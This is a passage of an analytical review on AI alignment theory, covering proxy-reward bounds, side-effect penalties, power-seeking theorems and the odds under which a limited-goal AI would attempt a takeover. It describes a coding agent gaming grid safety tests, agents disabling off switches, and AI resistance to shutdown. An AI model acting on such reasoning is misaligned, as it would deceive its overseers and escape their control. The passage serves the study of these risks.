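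Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value is the expected true reward of the best policy that anyone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's wishes. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless but doing no great harm. The primordial value is the expected true reward when a fully capable AI optimises the best reward function that anyone could choose with the same lack of knowledge. A superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world into something that might look nothing like the present one. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between these baselines. Such an outcome could be extinction, but it doesn't have to be.

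Their more practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and modifies the simulator so that the software still passes. This reduces outages but creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could rule out this trick after noticing it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. An agent that acted at random would probably cause only minor problems.

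The main theorem gives the minimum information that a safe proxy needs:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,D\!\left(V^{\dagger}\,\Vert\,\bar V+\tfrac{1}{2}\bar\sigma\right).$$

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward r* and the proxy r̂. V† is the safety threshold, V̄ is the primordial value, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Here it compares two biased coins that land heads with the probabilities shown, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. p is the highest probability, for any single outcome, that a capable AI aiming for that outcome could bring it about, averaged over the environments the AI might face.

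The division by p is there because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. Suppose outcomes fall into a million groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. If a proxy ranks a safe outcome highest in just one group, the AI will almost certainly be limited to a different group, where it will choose whatever the proxy ranks highest. A safe proxy must rank a safe outcome highest in most of the groups, which requires something like a million times as much information.

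If the threshold is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy then needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger in practice. For the coding agent, they suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

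However, D depends on how many bits it takes to find a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to describe one completely. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough. With a threshold of 0.5, D would reach a terabyte only if safe outcomes were rarer than one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. They might be that rare for a superintelligent AI that could rearrange matter freely, since very few arrangements of matter contain living people. This is much less plausible for an AI whose options all resemble the present world.

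The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good tells you nothing about an almost identical one. Real reward models, however, generalise between similar cases. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known clusters and every outcome in a cluster has the same reward. The formula is the same, but p now refers to reaching any outcome in a cluster. They argue that clustering would change little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

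That argument works for narrow clusters but not for broad ones. Suppose a cluster such as "the grid works and nobody gets hurt" contains ten million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 99.995%, so p is close to 1 and the multiplier has almost no effect. The theorem is therefore most worrying if human values are too intricate for outcomes to be grouped into a manageable number of broad clusters.

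Another assumption is that what people value is independent of what the AI can attain. This is doubtful while the AI's options remain close to the status quo, because people have spent centuries arranging the world to suit themselves.

Because the true reward is bounded, the danger doesn't depend on infinite stakes or on people wanting unlimited amounts of anything. The theorem also holds for proxies of any shape, so a designer can't avoid the result by capping the AI's utility function or making it risk-averse. It covers proxies that rate many outcomes as equally good, but only because the model breaks ties using a fixed list, whereas a real AI might break them by doing nothing.

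Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can be useful if the AI is limited in how hard it optimises. They let the AI depart from the best uninformed policies only as far as the proxy reward justifies, and a parameter λ sets how hard it optimises. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy that fits within them, with some λ above zero, lets the AI do better than the contemporary value. The only other condition is that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. They call this result Goldilocks' Law. In the example with two goods, the AI would ideally stop near a = 6.

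The proof uses a proxy made up of a weakened copy of the true reward plus random noise. Mild optimisation favours the better policies on average, but intense optimisation mostly finds outcomes where the noise is high. The theorem shows that a suitable λ exists, but it doesn't show how to find it or how large the benefit is. Real proxies can also have systematic errors, like the coding agent's reward for avoiding shutdowns.

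Developers already limit optimisation in similar ways, by keeping a language model close to its original version during further training or stopping the training early. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tested such limits on language models that were searching for loopholes in rules. The limits narrowed or slowed the search but did "not fundamentally alter the optimisation objective". A developer who relies on them would therefore have to keep them in place.

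The theorems assume that the designer specifies the proxy once, before the AI learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues see promise in continually updating the proxy instead, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. They also note that developers usually freeze a model's parameters before deployment. Such a model isn't explicitly maximising any outcome-based objective, though it might behave as if it were.

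### Putting a price on side effects

A designer who can't list everything that matters might still discourage the AI from changing things unnecessarily. In the example with two goods, suppose the AI maximises a − β|b − 4|, where β is the penalty for each unit of change in b. If β is above 1, the AI stops at a = 6, because the penalty for taking another unit of a would exceed the gain. If β is below 1, it takes everything it can. The result is all or nothing because the reward and the penalty are both linear. If the AI's utility from a were ln a and β were 1/8, it would stop at a = 8. The curvature of the AI's utility function made no difference without a penalty, but with one it affects how much the AI takes.

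Real penalties must work without naming b. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β times a measure of how far the world has departed from a baseline state. The penalty should be large enough to make a robot walk around a vase, but small enough to let it break eggs when someone has asked for an omelette. Their measure, relative reachability, is

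$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(\mathrm{reach}(s'_t;s)-\mathrm{reach}(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

Here s_t is the current state, s′_t is the baseline state, and S is the set of all states. The reach of one state from another ranges from 0, if the agent can never get there, to 1, if it is already there. In one version, the reach is also 1 if the agent can certainly get there eventually. The penalty is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach states.

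In one test, a box blocks the way to a goal in a small grid. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives scores for a version of it. Pushing the box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck, earns 45 points of visible reward but only 35 on the designer's true measure. Taking a detour and pushing the box sideways earns 43 on both. An agent that maximises visible reward therefore gains 2 points of it and loses 8 points of true value. Relative reachability corrects this because a box in a corner makes more states unreachable. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives both routes the maximum penalty because neither allows an exact return. Under the same rule, breaking one vase would receive the same penalty as breaking a hundred.

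The choice of baseline causes other problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any change, including changes that people want. In a test set in a conveyor-belt restaurant, the agent took a dish of sushi off the belt before a hungry customer could eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In another test, agents earned a reward by saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put it back on the belt because it would have broken without them.

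Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, and simulate what would follow in each case to catch delayed effects too. This avoided both problems in their tests. The method can still fail when doing nothing would be disastrous. If an AI is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the AI gets no penalty for spilling it.

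Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed, replaces the ability to reach states with the ability to pursue other goals:

$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

R is the reward for the task. Each Q_i is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for some other goal i, calculated once for taking action a in state s and once for doing nothing (∅). The denominator keeps the penalty on a sensible scale, and λ sets its strength. The designer doesn't need to know which goals matter. In one of the test grids, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects, presumably because breaking things interferes with many goals at once.

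Turner and colleagues' formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent about to be shut down would gain ability by escaping, and a penalty on losses alone would not deter this. Penalising gains can also discourage beneficial changes. Their basic version still failed the shutdown test because it compared disabling the off switch now with doing nothing now. The agent's prospects were nearly the same in both cases, since after doing nothing it could still disable the switch at the next step. With their settings and a goal that simply rewards staying on, the measured change was 1, whereas a comparison with actually being shut down would have given 250. They suggest looking several steps ahead, which requires a model of the environment.

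Whether a relative reachability penalty restrains an AI also depends on the form of the task reward. Relative reachability can never exceed 1, so the penalty for one step is at most its weight, β. An AI whose utility rises linearly with resources would accept that penalty for a large enough gain, such as control of a galaxy. Raising β enough to prevent this would also stop the AI from doing ordinary tasks with irreversible effects, such as making an omelette. A ceiling on the task reward would solve the problem, as long as β was large enough compared with the ceiling.

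Another solution is to rank the penalty above the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this with a penalty modelled on attainable utility preservation. The agent satisfies several safety goals, such as keeping its off switch working, in order of priority, and considers its task only when choosing between options that do equally well on all of them. No task reward, however large, can then justify a side effect. The drawback is that even a slight difference in a higher goal outweighs the whole task.

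Scale is a more basic obstacle. Krakovna and colleagues computed reachability between every pair of states, which is impractical outside tiny grids. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), such measures also require that the agent can observe the state, which makes them hard to apply to advanced agents in open-ended environments. The penalty in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses the agent's beliefs about the state instead, so it depends on their accuracy.

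*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points to a different weakness. Attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, which may overlap with what people need, but an AI could lock people out of a building while keeping its own access. A penalty on losses alone would not cover this. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) nevertheless penalises only negative changes, which also brings back the problem with shutdown.

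Language-model agents can cause side effects through their tools, such as sending a message to the wrong person. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained agents on examples of actions they must not take. None of the trained versions learned to ask the user which contact they meant when new tasks left this unclear.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to such agents by replacing the Q_i with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models. The method strengthens the penalty after a harmful action and weakens it after safe ones. This keeps the long-run rate of harmful actions near a target that the user sets, and it worked in tests where weaker overseers had to restrain a stronger, deliberately misaligned coding agent. But the guarantee applies to an average over many actions, and the method strengthens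 the penalty only after a harmful action, so it would have no chance to do so after a successful takeover.

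## Do most goals lead to power-seeking, as the theorems are said to show?

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that survival and resources help with a wide range of goals. Several researchers have since tried to prove the more exact claim that most goals would lead an agent to avoid shutdown and seek power, and their proofs work by counting goals.

You can make the simplest version of the counting argument without a theorem. Suppose an AI can bring about any one of n lasting outcomes, and one of these is its own shutdown. If we know nothing about its goal, shutdown is as likely as any other outcome to be the one it ranks highest, so it ranks highest for 1/n of goals. That is a third of goals with three outcomes and 0.1% with a thousand. The AI doesn't need a survival instinct to prefer staying on, because staying on lets it choose among all the outcomes except shutdown.

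Every outcome here is certain, so risk aversion makes no difference, and neither does a ceiling that the AI's utility approaches but never reaches.

### Two rooms and a shutdown state

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) extends the count to agents that make a sequence of choices. It uses a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states and actions that move the agent between them, sometimes with an element of chance. The agent's goal is a reward function, which gives each state a number. The agent collects the reward of every state it visits, discounted by γ at each step. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most discounted reward.

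In their main example, an agent stands at a junction with three exits and can't return once it has left:

- One exit leads to a shutdown state, where the agent remains for ever.
- The left exit leads to a room with two places. The agent can stay in one of them as long as it likes, but it must leave the other after each visit.
- The right exit leads to a room with two places, and the agent can stay in either.

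Each room also has an entrance, which makes eight states in all. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the average, over possible goals, of the best that the agent could achieve from there:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

V*_R(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s if its reward function were R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't affect it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

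Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state, the agent can collect only that state's reward, which averages 1/2. In the right room, it can settle in the better of two places, and the higher of two random numbers averages 2/3. The left room's average falls between these. The table also gives the share of goals for which each exit is best.

| | Shutdown | Left room | Right room |
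|---|---|---|---|
| Power, for a very patient agent | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Best exit, for a very patient agent | 24% | 29% | 47% |
| Best exit, for an agent that cares only about the next step | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The patient agent is twice as likely to choose the right room as shutdown. The impatient agent gains nothing from having choices later, so it has no tendency either way. The prediction of power-seeking therefore depends on how far into the future the agent's goal extends.

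The percentages also depend on how the rewards were drawn. To avoid assuming a particular distribution, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and count its relabellings, which are the ways of assigning the same numbers to different states. Whenever the left exit is better than the right, swapping the rewards of the two rooms makes the right exit better, so at least as many relabellings favour the right exit as favour the left.

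This guarantees only that at least as many relabellings favour the right room as the left, which is weaker than "most" suggests. Suppose one state has a reward of 1 and the other seven have 0. Of the eight relabellings, three favour the right room, three favour the left, one favours shutdown, and one makes no difference.

The paper's result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For any particular state, most relabellings lead such an agent to settle elsewhere if it has other states to settle in. Shutdown is a state that leads nowhere else, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, whereas escaping leaves thousands of different endings within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour escape, though few resemble the game's actual scoring.

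Even by this count, the action that leads to more power is not always best for most goals. In another of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first is best for only a third of goals. For the other goals, the extra options don't make up for the detour.

### Imperfect agents and trained agents

Real AI systems don't find optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a looser condition. A decision rule is retargetable if changing the goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In a simplified Pac-Man with three endings (death, a cherry and an apple), suppose the utilities are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is worth 10 in two of the six possible orders. In both, swapping death's value with either fruit's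 makes an optimal agent choose to live.

If the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller one, then at least n/(n + 1) of relabellings either favour the larger set or leave the agent indifferent. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for a surprisingly wide range of agents:

- A maximiser, and an agent that minimises its utility.
- An agent that usually picks better outcomes but sometimes makes mistakes.
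- An agent that draws a few options at random and takes the best of them.
- A satisficer, which picks at random among the options that meet its standard.
- A quantiliser, which picks at random from a top fraction of the options, such as the best 10%.

The satisficer's result is weaker than the others. If it accepts any outcome worth at least 3, then when death is worth 10 or 5, death and one fruit both pass, and it is equally likely to choose either. It always survives only when death is worth 0. So two of the six relabellings favour survival, four are ties, and none favours death. The paper says that two-thirds favour survival for this rule too, but its numbers give one-third.

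Averaged over the six relabellings, all these agents die exactly a third of the time. So does an agent that ignores utility and picks one of the three endings at random, which means the result comes from the number of outcomes on each side rather than anything distinctive about pursuing a goal. This match depends on the random agent choosing between outcomes rather than actions. If it picked one of five buttons at random and four of them were fatal, it would usually die.

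Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods are generally more retargetable, in which case AIs would become more inclined to seek power as training methods improved. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a learning algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no change of reward can send it further. A better explorer can find a sword in another room, and will leave the first room whenever the sword carries more reward than the key there.

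But developers don't choose goals at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore counts only goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Several goals can meet this condition. In the game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels with a coin at the far end could have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

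Now suppose the trained agent enters a new situation, where it can shut down or continue, and from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. Training says nothing about the rewards of these new states, so we can swap them and still have a goal that fits. The proof then has three steps:

1. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but there are n other states that it can reach and keep revisiting. If it is patient enough, shutdown can be best only if its reward is higher than the reward of each of those n states.
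2. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of any one of them makes shutdown worse than continuing.
3. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore corresponds to n different goals that favour continuing, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is 90%.

The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is chosen at random from those that fit its training, and that no reward is negative. The last assumption matters because an agent that expected only negative rewards might prefer to be shut down.

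None of these results requires unlimited utility, so a ceiling on utility is not enough to make them inapplicable. The rewards in the two-room example never exceed 1, and the definition of POWER applies only when rewards are bounded. A flat stretch in the utility function can make a difference because it creates ties. If an AI already has everything it wants and would still have it after shutdown, it may be indifferent between shutdown and survival. The theorems compare only the goals with a strict preference, so they don't predict what that AI would do.

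### How much power, and how often?

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicted from his theorems that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. The paper on optimal policies is more cautious. It states that its results don't prove that superintelligent AIs will seek power, and it notes that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

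Turner and Tadepalli also note in a footnote that training by reward changes an AI's network but doesn't necessarily produce an AI that pursues the reward. Counting reward functions is therefore not the same as counting the goals that AIs will have. They speculate that different rewards would still instil different goals, and the theorem could then apply to the training process.

Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would be useful to many agents, that many would pursue it, and that many would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third predicts a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of nation-states, which can seek power without obliterating all their rivals, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people in other countries. Thorstad raises three objections to using the theorems as evidence for the third claim.

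Thorstad argues that the theorems address the wrong premise in the argument that AI would disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why nobody could stop an AI that was trying to do this, but it doesn't show that an AI would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it. By power, they mean a good position from which to achieve one's goals, which an AI that wanted to save the whales would value too.

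The best reply is that people control the off switch, so an AI determined to avoid shutdown has a reason to take that control away. Tarsney discusses when one agent's power comes at another's expense. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept anyone else's suggestion, they can all have complete power over the toppings. But if they want different things and refuse to defer, one of them can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't prevent it. An AI whose goals conflicted with ours would face the same problem. This explains how avoiding shutdown could lead to disempowering people, but not how often it would, because an AI might find it easier to hide a copy of itself or to be so useful that nobody wanted to switch it off.

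Thorstad argues that if the theorems were a good guide to behaviour, the danger would be easy to remove. Developers could replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. With 100 states in Dreamland and random rewards as before, Dreamland would be the best exit from the junction for about 97% of goals.

If we accept this result, the problem has a simple solution. Replying that a sophisticated AI would see all the states of Dreamland as much the same means giving up counting states as a way to predict behaviour, which is the method used to make the prediction about shutdown.

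Turner and Tadepalli's work on *Montezuma's Revenge* suggests a reply. In one version of their analysis, the reward depends only on the items the player holds at the end. If every item has some positive value, a Dreamland with no items is never attractive, however many states it has. Likewise, an AI that cared about features of the outside world would have little interest in Dreamland. But this reply requires knowing which features training would lead an AI to care about. The objection defeats a simple count of states, but not a count based on a realistic account of what AIs learn to value.

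Relabelled versions of an agent's values are **motivationally inert**, meaning that they don't affect what the agent does. The number that favour power-seeking matters only if the agent could easily have had one of them instead. Thorstad gives the example of meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and if blackmail and murder were also options, most relabellings would favour a crime. His good behaviour isn't a matter of luck in either case. Similarly, a superintelligent AI with a reasonable capacity for moral learning might reliably conclude that it should accept shutdown rather than disempower humanity.

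Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is a partial answer, because it counts only goals that fit an agent's training. But it still assumes that training leaves the agent's values in new situations entirely to chance. CoinRun is a warning that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but it is also evidence against that assumption. The goal its agent learned was not random, because it had matched the right one throughout training.

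Another possible answer is that training favours power-seeking goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an AI with such a goal would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and the high rewards it earned would strengthen the goal. This answer doesn't rely on counting goals, but the AI must already have a misaligned goal and understand that it is in training. The theorems don't show whether training would produce such an AI.

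### What random desires favour

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants that an AI's desires might be random and asks what would follow. His imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia, assigns a number to each complete way the world could be. Each number is drawn independently at random, with probabilities symmetric around the same average.

Suppose Sia makes a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences. Gallow proves that each act is equally likely to be the better one by her standards. This is true even if one act destroys her, because the world will continue without her and she may prefer what happens in it.

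He does find that Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her present desires, and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources.

The bias against leaving things to chance can be small. Suppose Sia has three options: one certain outcome, and two coin tosses between other outcomes. If her desires follow a normal distribution, the certain outcome is best 37% of the time and each coin toss 32%. The coin tosses are slightly less likely to be best because averaging good outcomes with bad ones makes an extremely high expected utility less likely. In a one-off choice, no act can be more than 50% likely to be best, because it has only a 50% chance of beating any single alternative.

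The bias towards later choices can be much larger. If one act leads to a choice among nine outcomes and another leads to a single outcome, the first act is better for 90% of desires. But more choices don't always mean more power over people. As Thorstad reports, Gallow argues that disempowering humanity could reduce Sia's options by leaving her fewer agents to interact with. The biases can also conflict, since an act might open up more choices but leave more to chance. When a reader proposed a case of this kind, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

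Like Carlsmith, Gallow stresses that something useful may not be worth the effort of getting it. If Sia's only goal were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would only delay the milk.

In one reply to Gallow's finding about survival, Tarsney points out that a living agent can usually choose to do nothing, which with some idealisation has the same effects as being dead. Survival then keeps every option that death offers and adds others. The two results are compatible, because Gallow's even odds apply to a one-off choice, while Tarsney's agent can choose again later. When an agent gives up nothing by surviving and will have further choices, the bias towards later choices that Gallow identifies favours survival.

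*The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts that random desires don't favour survival but argues that many particular goals do. Most jobs that people would give an AI require it to keep operating for some time, so early shutdown makes success less likely. However, this doesn't establish how much the AI would lose by being shut down, or what it would do to avoid the loss. An AI that could hand its work to a replacement might lose very little.

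Gallow's finding about desire preservation also has critics. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent makes no mistake by abandoning a goal, because it hasn't failed to pursue any goal it still has. But a paperclip maximiser deciding today whether to change its goal will still count the paperclips it would lose.

Gallow invites critics of his assumptions to propose a different distribution of desires. The most doubtful assumption is that the numbers an AI gives to different worlds are independent. An AI that wanted paperclips would give similar numbers to worlds with similar quantities of paperclips, so worlds in which it had more steel would tend to score higher.

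### When agents can be ranked by power

Tarsney makes weaker assumptions about random goals. In his model, an agent moves through a decision tree, which is a branching diagram of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities lie between 0 and 1, so all his results concern bounded utility. Its utility function is random in a sense that requires only three things:

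- Symmetry: swapping the utilities of different outcomes gives a function that is equally likely.
- Regularity: no kind of utility function has zero probability, however strange it is.
- Non-uniformity: the agent almost certainly doesn't value all outcomes equally.

An agent's power depends on the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. If position A offers every lottery that position B does and some others, a random agent is more likely to choose A, though it may be indifferent if it has no use for the extra lotteries. If A extends the range of B in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose A, because it can always improve on B's best lottery by shifting some probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Money and energy come close to extending an agent's range in this way. The agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad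 outcome to reach A.

Real choices usually involve trade-offs, so one option rarely offers everything that another does. Tarsney allows for some trade-offs by relabelling outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do. If option A offers every lottery that option B would offer after a relabelling, a random agent is at least as likely to choose A as B. It is strictly more likely to choose A if A also extends beyond the relabelled range in every direction.

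No definition of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts what random agents will choose. Tarsney proves this with an example that works for any number of outcomes. Suppose there are ten outcomes and two options. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, leaving the rest at 1/12 each.

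An agent that is easy to please, with nine outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, prefers the option that rules out the bad outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and nine worth 0, prefers the option that makes the good outcome more likely, which gives it 1/4 instead of 1/9. Tarsney's assumptions allow either kind of agent to be far more common than the other, so we can't tell from them which option a random agent is more likely to choose.

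This problem matters less when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power gives every agent its highest possible utility, whether it is easy or hard to please, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be most informative about AIs with a good chance of gaining that much control. If AIs operate among many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, the thesis may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

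Tarsney leaves open how many random agents would seek power when the attempt could fail and leave them much worse off. The answer depends on the form of their utility functions. Suppose an AI can accept shutdown or resist it. If it resists, it gets its favourite outcome (utility 1) if it wins and its least favourite (utility 0) if it loses. It will therefore resist if its chance of winning is higher than the utility it assigns to shutdown.

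Let that utility be a random number between 0 and 1. Taking the cube root of all the AI's utilities moves them closer to 1 and makes it easier to please, while cubing them makes it harder to please. Neither operation changes how the AI ranks the outcomes. The table gives the share of AIs that would resist.

| Chance of winning | Easy to please | Unchanged | Hard to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 10% | 46% |
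| 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 79% |
| 90% | 73% | 90% | 97% |
| Certain | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When winning is certain, the three kinds of AI behave identically, as they would in the simple count of outcomes. When the chance of winning is 10%, the hard-to-please AIs are more than 400 times as likely to resist as the easy-to-please ones.

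## Would an AI with a limited goal stop once it had enough?

An AI that is easy to please has little to gain from resisting people, so it will resist only if it is very likely to succeed. A designer could make an AI easy to please by limiting its goal, for example by capping its utility, asking for a fixed quantity of something, confining the goal to a certain time or place, making the AI dislike effort, or letting it accept any option that is good enough. Critics argue that a capable AI would get around all of these limits.

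### The odds an AI would need

Suppose an AI cares only about whether a million paperclips exist. Its utility is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, so its expected utility is the probability that it meets the target. Call that probability s if the AI cooperates with people. If it attempts a takeover, it wins with probability p. Its chance of meeting the target is r after a win and f after a defeat. The AI attempts a takeover when

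$$p\,r+(1-p)\,f>s.$$

If winning guarantees the paperclips and losing rules them out, r is 1 and f is 0, so the AI attempts a takeover when p is greater than s. The table compares two AIs of this kind with the paperclip maximiser, which would risk a star to win a galaxy if its chance of winning were better than one in 100 billion.

| Chance of winning | Unlimited goal | Target, s = 0.9 | Target, s = 0.999 |
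|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Takeover | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| 95% | Takeover | Takeover | Cooperation |
| 99.95% | Takeover | Takeover | Takeover |

The AI with s = 0.999 would gain only 0.001 by winning and lose 0.999 by failing, so it would need odds of winning better than 999 to 1.

The result depends heavily on f. Suppose the paperclips are already in a warehouse, and people would switch off a defeated AI but probably leave its paperclips alone. If f is 0.998, the AI would lose no more by failing than it would gain by winning, so it will attempt a takeover whenever its odds are better than even. If f equals s, it will attempt one given any chance of winning. An AI that already has what it wants can therefore be willing to accept worse odds than one that still needs people's help.

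A takeover could also put the target at risk, since a war might destroy the warehouse. If r is below s, the AI will cooperate even if it is certain to win.

People's behaviour affects s, because they might switch the AI off, change its goal or build a rival AI that wants the same steel. Saklakov models the conflict as a game in which people who expect a takeover have reason to shut the AI down first. He finds that no stable peace is possible if the AI loses nothing by attempting a takeover. His model holds the AI's incentive fixed, but he notes that the incentive could grow if the AI expected an attack. A limited goal keeps an AI peaceful only if it expects people to let it reach that goal. Distrust could lower s from 0.999 to 0.9, and the chance of success the AI needed before attempting a takeover would then fall from 99.9% to 90%.

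### The agent that keeps checking

Bostrom's best-known argument against fixed targets is that the AI can never be certain it has met them. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on a chapter of his 2014 book, gives the example of an agent that wants only to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it might still have miscounted, or its memories might be false, so it always prefers making more certain that there are ten to doing nothing. Bostrom expects such an agent to harm people by turning most of the available resources into infrastructure for its goal. A ceiling on utility doesn't prevent this, because the agent's expected utility stays below the ceiling while any doubt remains.

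Bostrom is right that an agent whose only goal is to make a set number of paperclips has no reason to stop. Whether it has a reason to take over depends on how much it still doubts its count. It can reduce that doubt by recounting, which takes few resources and provokes nobody. Suppose the first count has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and each recount divides the remaining doubt by ten. After three recounts, the doubt is one in a million. Using all the world's computers could then add at most a millionth to the agent's expected utility. If the agent would lose the paperclips in a failed takeover, it would need a better than 99.9999% chance of success to justify trying.

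Recounting could not remove every doubt, since the agent's camera might be faulty. But the agent could ask someone else to look, which is still much safer than fighting. The argument is therefore weak for an AI that people could defeat. It is much stronger for an AI that could take over at almost no risk, or one that would keep its paperclips even if it lost.

A penalty for using resources can make the AI stop checking. Suppose each recount reduces the AI's utility by 0.00001. The first recount reduces doubt by 0.0009 and the second by 0.00009, so both are worth doing. The third would reduce it by only 0.000009, so the AI stops. Because the penalty is part of the AI's utility function, the AI has no more reason to remove it than to remove its interest in paperclips.

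The designer still has to decide whose use of resources counts. If only the AI's own electricity counts, the AI can have another machine do the recounting. If everybody's electricity counts, the AI can raise its utility by cutting off people's power. The penalty for using resources should cover all use that results from the AI's decisions, including use by machines it builds. Measuring that requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and penalties for side effects have the same difficulty.

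One member of the reading group suggested asking the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world. The member argued that an AI that couldn't understand the second part of this request couldn't be relied on to understand the first part either. That is a fair point about understanding, but developers would still have to make the AI care about both parts. They would at least have a commercial reason to try, since, as another member remarked, no one would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimising.

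### One preference among many

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book, they make the broader argument that an AI with many complicated preferences would have a use for all the resources in the universe if even one of those preferences could never be satisfied. Satisfying the others wouldn't be enough, because the AI could still use more resources to pursue that one. People, for example, want only so much oxygen, but most would go on improving the world for a long time if it were easy.

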